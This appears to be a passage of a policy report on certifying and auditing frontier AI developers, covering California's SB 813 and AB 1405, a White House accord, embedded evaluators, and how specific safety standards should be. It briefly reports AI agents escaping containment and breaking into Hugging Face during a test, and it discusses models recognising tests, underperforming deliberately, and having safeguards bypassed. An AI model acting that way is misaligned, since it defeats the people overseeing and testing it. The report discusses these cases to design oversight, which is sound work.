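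Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies rather than models, proposed voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would license private bodies, and each would publish its own technical standards and audit the developers that applied for its certificate. Nobody could sue a certified developer for harm that a customer caused by misusing its model, but a reckless or deceitful developer would lose this protection. The private body could withdraw a developer's certificate, and government could withdraw the body's licence.

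Ball's plan rewards developers for getting certified instead of requiring it, so it works only if the reward is worth more to them than certification costs. If certification costs a developer $20 million a year and it expects to pay $5 million a year in claims that certification would block, it will stay out. If it expects to pay $50 million, it will join, but its victims will lose the right to that money. The plan therefore attracts the most developers when victims stand to lose the most, and the public gains only if certification prevents enough harm to make up for that loss.

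### What California enacted

An early version of California's SB 813 resembled Ball's plan. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms, based on plans to ensure "acceptable mitigation of risk". In lawsuits over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A later version, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have set up a standards commission and covered audits against an "advanced safety standard". Legislators removed all these provisions.

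On 9 September 2026 the governor signed what remained of the bill. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show that it is competent and independent, and must propose the benchmarks and methods it would use. To help identify standards, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

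A verifier may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must have a procedure for suspending or removing verifiers, and must consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

The law does not define acceptable risk or require the agency to define it. Each verifier uses its own method to measure risk, and the agency decides whether the verifier is competent. Two verifiers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model without either breaking a rule.

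Developers don't have to hire a certifier, and those that do will gain much less than under the early version of the law, because an audit to a recognised standard is now only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An audit may help a careful developer in court, but a plaintiff could presumably use a critical audit as evidence against a careless one.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check whether an AI company has the internal controls that state law requires. From January 2029, nobody may sell such an audit in California without joining a public register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must meet several conditions:

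- They may not audit their own work or have an interest in the client that would impair their independence, although a reasonable fee does not count as one.
- They may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the same subject in the past 12 months.
- They must give the client a signed report on any deficiencies, whether it followed its own safety rules, and what the auditor could not examine.
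- They must keep their evidence for ten years.

The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to correct the violation. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from some of the requirements, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

Earlier drafts of the law would have banned an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. The auditor gives the report to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it.

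### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems.

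The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding", as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so they will help decide what their auditors look for.

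Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further earlier that month by promising to let evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have usually received only a finished model shortly before its release, so they have learned little about the company's monitoring or how its staff respond to warnings.

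Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

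METR is the only organization in the top tier. Its researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to US regulators' practice of stationing examiners permanently in the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it.

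OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks and less freedom. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats this right to explain its own limits as an essential part of the agreement.

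Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying one of the four, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to its client has a reason to stay on good terms with that client, even if the evaluation is free.

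### What verifiers had done by December 2026

California had not designated any verifiers under SB 813 by December, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney. The register of auditors may not open until 2029, and Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028.

The reviews completed so far were voluntary. METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating and, with Redwood Research, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher, and that OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the reviewers could not independently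 disclose what it had removed.

The pilot found weaknesses, so a voluntary review can be worth doing. But two researchers spent three weeks examining one monitoring system, which is not an audit of the company, and their public summary gives outsiders little evidence about OpenAI's other safeguards.

### An industry regulator like FINRA

Some proposals would give AI developers a single self-regulatory organisation instead of competing verifiers. They are modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees US securities brokers. A broker that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA and pay fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

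A FINRA for AI would resemble INPO, the nuclear operators' body, with legal powers added. A developer could not switch to a more lenient verifier, and could not resign without leaving the business. However, FINRA has thousands of members, while an AI body might have a dozen, a few of which would provide most of its budget. Those few would also employ many of the people qualified to work for it. Compulsory membership also does not guarantee good supervision. In 2009, FINRA's own review found that it had missed warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a multibillion-dollar fraud.

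The table compares these designs with New Zealand's.

| Design | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | What the verifier measures | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's certifiers | The owner, often a developer | The owner | Whether a building meets the code's results | Building Industry Authority |
| Regulatory markets | The AI developer, from a licensed list | The AI developer | Progress towards results that government sets | Government |
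| Ball's plan | The AI developer, if it opts in | Probably the AI developer | Compliance with the private body's standards | Government |
| SB 813 | The AI developer, if it wants one | Usually the AI developer | Risk, by methods the verifier proposes | The state agency |
| White House accord | The company | Probably the company | Whether the company's own controls work | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Varies; METR has historically refused fees for evaluations | Subjects agreed with the company | The company, by ending access |
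| A FINRA for AI | Nobody; one body covers every member | Members, through fees | Compliance with rules that government approves | Government |

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

In most of these designs the company chooses its verifier, as building developers did in New Zealand. Suppose there are five licensed verifiers, and each has an 80% chance of rejecting a weak safety argument. If the company can ask only one, it has a 20% chance of approval. If it can ask all five and they decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), even if all five are honest and none lowers its standards.

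Regulators could discourage this by requiring verifiers to report every refusal, or by assigning verifiers to developers at random. SB 813 and AB 1405 include neither measure. Random assignment would also weaken the verifier's fear of losing a client. A ban on result-based fees does not remove that fear, because a verifier that refuses to certify a large client may receive its full fee and never work for that client again.

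Hadfield and Clark rely on government to remove verifiers that do this, as does Ball. New Zealand's Building Industry Authority had the same role but did not check certifiers well enough. An agency needs money and expert staff to do better. California's SB 813 would have allowed verifiers to be charged fees to cover the cost of supervising them, but legislators removed that power. AB 1405 does let the agency charge auditors fees to cover the cost of running the register.

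Measuring results is also harder for AI disasters than for leaks. Suppose a careful verifier has two clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a careless verifier has two clients with a 2% chance each. After five years, the careful verifier has a 90% chance of a clean record (0.99¹⁰) and the careless one has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰). Government would learn very little from the absence of disasters. It would have to judge verifiers by more frequent events, such as attempted escapes or safeguards that outsiders break, and somebody would have to set limits for these. SB 813 does not assign that job to anyone, while ARI's proposal for a federal regulator with minimum standards would at least give it to a public body.

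### Inspecting the work before it is covered up

A certifier who visits a finished house cannot see the frame behind the cladding. Similarly, a tester who receives a finished model may not be able to tell how the company trained it or what it did on the company's own computers. Embedded evaluators can examine both, so they address a weakness like the one in New Zealand's law, which specified no inspections during construction.

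Embedded evaluators are also better qualified than New Zealand's certifiers were. METR and Apollo specialise in finding failures that developers have missed, and METR and Redwood found some at OpenAI. But New Zealand's building inspectors could at least refuse a certificate. An embedded evaluator who finds that a training run is unsafe can tell the company and perhaps later the public, but can't stop the run. The evaluator's influence depends on the company's fear of a bad report, and the company has less to fear if it can remove the evidence supporting that report.

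### When the damage comes late

Leaks took years to appear, and by then many of the responsible builders and certifiers had gone out of business. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a verifier has assets of $20 million and approves a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the verifier cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $200,000. A fee of $1 million would make approval profitable even if a court were certain to hold the verifier responsible.

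Compulsory insurance could make the verifier more careful, because an insurer with more to lose would have a reason to inspect the verifier's work. But New Zealand required its private building certifiers to carry insurance, and insurers withdrew only after the damage had become obvious. Insurers would have even less experience with AI disasters and might refuse to cover the largest ones.

Developers have more money than verifiers, so victims have a better chance of compensation if developers remain liable. Liability also gives developers a reason to want a verifier that finds problems. Ball's plan would weaken that reason in cases of customer misuse, the risk his certificates are meant to control. Victims in those cases would have to seek compensation from the customer, who may be unable to pay or impossible to find. California's final law avoids this by keeping developers liable.

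## Which kind of standard suits which AI safety practice

California's final law keeps developers liable for harm, and some scholars would rely mainly on the threat of liability. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent them, and officials don't have to know what that way is. Liability therefore leaves a firm as free to choose its methods as the loosest output-based standard does.

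### Making developers pay for harm

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when firms know more than officials about their own risks. It is also usually cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone is hurt. Regulation works better when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully, perhaps because the harm appears late or has several possible causes. Shavell thought the best policy would often combine the two.

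Developers know far more about frontier models than officials do, which favours liability. But developers, like verifiers, could not pay for the worst disasters. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion could spend $300 million on a safeguard that removes a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. But the developer can pay at most the $200 billion it owns, so the safeguard would save it only $200 million in expected damages, and it has no financial reason to buy it. If victims could trace the disaster to the developer only half the time, the expected saving would fall to $100 million.

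The legal scholar Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a remedy in which courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. In the example, expected damages are $800 million too low. If the same weakness also had a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident, a court could make up the difference by adding $80 billion in punitive damages for that accident. But the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss, and these would be 1,600 times the loss.

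Liability can be more effective against harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for the responsible party to pay for, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. For rarer and larger harms, government has to influence what developers do beforehand, so it has to choose which kind of standard to use.

### Whether AI is too varied for fixed rules

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that standards for AI should mainly be management-based. A fixed rule suits things that are alike and cause harm in ways the regulator understands. AI includes self-driving cars, social media feeds and hiring tools, which cause different harms for different reasons and keep changing. A simple rule may fail even within one of these uses. For example, a ban on using race as a variable does not stop a model from inferring race from postcodes, and it may keep the developer from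 checking whether the model discriminates.

Coglianese and Crum would instead require a firm to document what its system is for, list the ways it could fail, test it and monitor it in use. They discuss a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to work out what she was. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. That is plausible, though it is easier to think of the right test after an accident.

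Coglianese and Crum still see a place for some fixed rules. A regulator could require a chatbot to give a crisis hotline number when someone asks how to harm themselves, and an AI braking system could face the same test as any other brakes. They also accept that firms may produce plans as a formality unless someone audits them.

The argument from variety is strongest for harms that depend on how people use AI, and weaker for what happens inside a frontier developer before release. For example, a thief copies a frontier model's weights in the same way whatever customers use the model for, and only about a dozen companies have such weights to protect.

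*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) concludes instead from the same variety that governments should regulate applications rather than models. General-purpose models have no shared purpose, so rules for them tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Regulating applications suits a medical chatbot, whose risks a health regulator can study. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had built an application. In the formal model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), weak rules for application builders alone can also make products less safe, because the original developer then leaves safety work to the builders.

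### How specific a rule should be

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a matter of degree. Its scale runs from principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, to rules that specify a method of training or testing.

Both input-based and output-based standards can be vague or specific. A duty to keep risk acceptable is a vague output-based standard, and a maximum success rate for attacks on a safeguard would be a specific one. A duty to have a safety framework is a vague input-based standard, and a ban on internet access during training is a specific one.

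Schuett and colleagues decide how specific a requirement can be by asking how well people understand the risk, whether a known action would reduce it, how much firms need legal certainty, and how far firms' interests match the public's. A legislature, a regulator or a standards body could supply the details. The choice among them depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose interests fit the purpose, and whether a higher body can supervise a lower one.

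They apply these questions to nine practices that the UK government listed in 2023, before its AI Safety Summit.

| Practice | How specific the requirement should be | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which abilities |
| Capability evaluations and adversarial testing | Abstract, even in voluntary standards | Testing is still more art than science, and developers know best how to bring out their own models' abilities |
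| Reporting to government and others | Specific | Officials know what to ask for, and firms have reasons to withhold it |
| Security, including model weights | In between | The details are complex, but national security experts understand many of the threats |
| Channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Software firms have long experience, but nobody is sure how to repair some model flaws |
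| Labels for AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Other fields have standards to adapt, though people can tamper with watermarks |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract, but more specific on access for outside researchers | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing misuse | Abstract, though standards could set targets | The best techniques keep changing |
| Controls on training data | Abstract | Nobody knows the full range of risks that data can create |

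Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting mostly with principles, supervising developers closely and adding rules as good practice emerges. Supervision might include having regulators work permanently in developers' offices.

Events have supported their answer on reporting. They expected US agencies to write specific requirements under President Biden's executive order. After the order was repealed, the states wrote detailed reporting rules, so lack of knowledge was not the obstacle to writing specific requirements.

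Schuett and colleagues' answer on safety frameworks needs changing. In 2024 they could describe a typical framework as including a commitment to pause if the developer could not put the promised safeguards in place. Anthropic and OpenAI have since loosened their commitments, so a law that requires a framework but does not specify its contents no longer secures a pause. They thought that legislation could already be at least as specific as the commitments 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul that year, and this now looks like the least a legislature should do.

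The 2023 list also has no separate heading for containing a model during training and internal use. Its security heading is about protecting AI systems from theft and leaks. After the escapes of 2026, containment needs its own rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains why existing law fits agents poorly: the EU AI Act mainly regulates models and systems as separate products, but the danger from an agent depends on what it does in a real setting, and several companies may share responsibility for it.

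The most doubtful assumption behind the recommendations is that regulators will find it easier to judge whether a developer's practices are adequate than to write rules. Meat inspectors could not judge many hazard plans, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's safety analysis. A regulator supervising only a dozen AI developers could do better if it hired enough specialists. But METR, which already had specialists, needed eleven weeks to study one question at one company. Until governments have comparable staff, they may achieve more with a few crude rules that ordinary inspectors can check than with a principle that nobody in government can apply.

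### Minimum contents for a safety plan

Advocates of minimum standards, such as ARI, object that a developer can satisfy a planning law with a weak plan. Their best argument is that under a planning law, a careful company that keeps a costly promise loses business to a competitor that never made one, whereas a minimum standard would impose the cost on both.

Opponents warn that a minimum may soon go out of date, and that companies already doing more may decide the minimum is enough. How serious these problems are depends on what the minimum covers. A law could require every developer to test whether its models can help with cyberattacks. That rule would go out of date slowly, but a developer could comply with a careless test. If the law named a specific test, compliance would be easy to check, but the test might be obsolete within a year.

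A third possibility is to require a minimum level of effort, such as giving testers tools, time and access at least as good as those of a well-funded attacker. This requirement would become stricter as attackers' tools improved, without anyone rewriting it. An inspector could compare the testing budget and tools with what attackers were known to use, which is easier than judging the whole plan. People would still disagree about which attackers to use for the comparison.

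### Standards from private bodies

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that voluntary technical standards would govern AI better than traditional regulation. Companies, academics and civil society groups often write such standards together, as they did for much of the internet. The participants know the technology, can respond quickly when it changes, and can try competing standards in parallel. The same standard can also apply in many countries. Mueller and Yoo accept that private standards are not binding and that industry may capture the process, but they want critics to compare these weaknesses with those of real governments, not with an ideal regulator.

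That comparison is fair, but the internet is a favourable example. Phone makers have a commercial reason to follow wireless standards, because a phone that doesn't follow them can't connect. A developer that ignores a containment standard still has a working model, and may finish it sooner. Schuett and colleagues also doubt that private bodies always act quickly, since many parties may have to agree on each revision, and question whether these bodies know enough about developers' unpublished methods.

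A later essay, *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026), adds that standards help the several companies behind an AI product agree on who is responsible for what. Yoo wants standards to include performance requirements and levels of acceptable risk. He cites similar advice from Australia's Productivity Commission, which favours regulating outcomes where possible because rules about particular technologies soon become outdated. He also wants standards to compare risks with those of realistic alternatives instead of with zero risk. Human drivers are the obvious comparison for a self-driving car, but there is no established accident rate to use for an agent that escapes from a training run.

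A standard written by industry can be input-based or output-based, and it may or may not be enforced. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, is input-based and came from an industry body, and regulators give it force by accepting it as a way to meet the law. The EU does something similar with the standards it commissions, by presuming that a firm that follows one complies with the law. For AI, this approach would combine engineers' knowledge with a regulator's penalties, provided that officials could refuse a weak standard.

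### The two-question test for five practices

Coglianese and Lazer applied their test to whole industries, asking whether government can measure the result cheaply and whether firms are alike and stable. In frontier AI, the answers differ from one safety practice to another, even within the same company.

| Practice | Can government measure the result? | Are developers alike and stable? | Suitable form | What an inspector would look at | How a developer could meet the letter and miss the purpose |
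|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | No; a theft may go unnoticed | Fairly; they use similar data centres and access controls | Prescriptive minimum, with break-in tests | Who can copy the weights, access records, results of staged attacks | Guard the main copy and neglect copies on research machines |
| Capability evaluation | Only in part; a score shows the least a model can do | No; methods change with each model | Management-based, with a minimum level of effort | Full test records, tools and time used, signs that the model recognised the test | Stop looking for a better setup once the score is safely low |
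| Containment during training and internal use | In part; monitors can count the attempts they detect | In part; isolation methods are similar, but models and tasks change | A few prescriptive rules within a management-based safety case | Network settings, exceptions to the rules, staged escapes, response times | Block the internet but leave a tool that can reach it |
| Safeguards at release | In part; testers can measure how hard they are to bypass | No; developers combine different methods | Output-based for a few defined dangers, management-based for the rest | Results of independent attacks on the version that customers use | Train the safeguard to block the attacks in the test |
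| Incident reporting | No; nobody can count what firms leave out | Yes; all can use the same definitions and form | Prescriptive | Internal alerts compared with the reports sent to government | Define incidents so narrowly that few qualify |

The test is easiest to apply to weight security and incident reporting, where officials can't measure the result but can specify a procedure that suits every developer. According to Schuett and colleagues, experts had already drafted fairly prescriptive guidelines on AI security by 2024. A rule could, for example, limit how many people may copy the weights and require two of them to approve each transfer. An inspector would still need to stage a break-in, because thieves look for weaknesses that the rules don't cover.

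Capability evaluation is poorly suited to standards that prescribe either methods or results, and Coglianese and Lazer recommend planning rules for such cases. It is also the practice a developer gains most from doing badly, because a low score saves it money. A plan for evaluation therefore needs more outside scrutiny than a plan for weight security, which the developer has its own reasons to get right.

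Containment does not fit the test neatly. A rule against live internet access is simple enough to apply to every developer, and OpenAI has adopted one for training its frontier models. But some useful training tasks involve websites, and internal agents may need access to real systems. A fixed rule can cover ordinary situations, while the developer writes a safety case for each exception. The regulator should be able to see how many exceptions there are, because a rule with hundreds of them has little effect.

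### What it would take to move to stricter forms

A regulator that starts with plans can replace parts of them once it knows what to require. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) takes from earlier work a list of three parts that an output-based standard needs: a requirement, a criterion and a test. The requirement describes the aim in words, which is all an order to "be safe" does. The criterion puts a number on the aim, and the test shows whether the firm has reached that number.

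Incident reporting should come first, because the other practices depend on its data. A bare count of escape attempts would be misleading, since a developer that runs more agents will usually see more attempts. If one company records 40 attempts in 20 million hours of agent work and another records 10 in 2 million, the second has fewer attempts but a higher rate, at 5 per million hours compared with 2. To compare rates, regulators need a common definition of an attempt and similar monitoring at each company. They should not penalise a high rate at first, or companies will have a reason to look less carefully for attempts.

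For containment, the measurement could come from staged escapes. An outside team would secretly make an agent behave as if it were breaking out, and record whether the monitors raised an alarm within, say, 30 minutes. By the rule of three, if the monitors caught all of 60 independent escapes, the regulator could be 95% confident that the monitors miss fewer than 5% of escapes of that kind. This would be a workable output-based standard for monitoring, but it would not show how the monitors handle a method the outside team had not thought of, so the regulator would have to keep the prescriptive rules on isolation.

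Safeguards at release could be judged by how many hours skilled attackers need to bypass them. Suppose attackers find bypasses at a steady rate, and a regulator wants that rate to be no more than one per 2,000 hours. To be 95% confident of this, the regulator needs 6,000 hours of attacks without a success. At $150 an hour, the test would cost $900,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford.

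The threshold is hard to set. If 10,000 members of the public each spent an hour a day trying to break a safeguard that just met this criterion, they would succeed about five times a day. A useful standard would have to require a much lower rate, or also measure how quickly the developer found and closed each gap. Anthropic's comparison of its automated attacks with its public reward programme suggests that developers can already collect some of this data.

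Rules for securing model weights can become more detailed without a new way to measure theft. Staged break-ins show which controls fail, and the regulator can then add to the list of required controls. Montgomery and colleagues describe letting a firm use an alternative that gives equivalent protection, so that such lists don't block better methods. This creates some uncertainty for the firm, because it has to persuade the regulator first.

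Output-based rules would not necessarily be shorter or simpler. After decades of revision, the EPA's instructions for testing engine emissions had become so detailed that manufacturers employed teams of engineers to follow them. Schuett and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators went the other way, starting with detailed rules and turning towards principles from the 1990s. But those regulators initially knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies, so they have more reason to begin with plans and learn from them.

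Capability evaluation will probably be the last of the five practices to move to a fixed method. Before a regulator could set a standard test, it would need to know how much ability the test missed. It could find out by giving the same model to an independent team with more time and better tools and comparing the scores. If a developer reports 40% on a set of hacking tasks and the outside team reaches 65%, the developer's method is too weak to serve as a standard. If the difference stayed within a few points over several generations of models, a fixed method would be easier to defend. The regulator would also have to establish that the models weren't deliberately underperforming for both teams. One partial check is to train a model to hide a known ability and see whether the testers can recover it.
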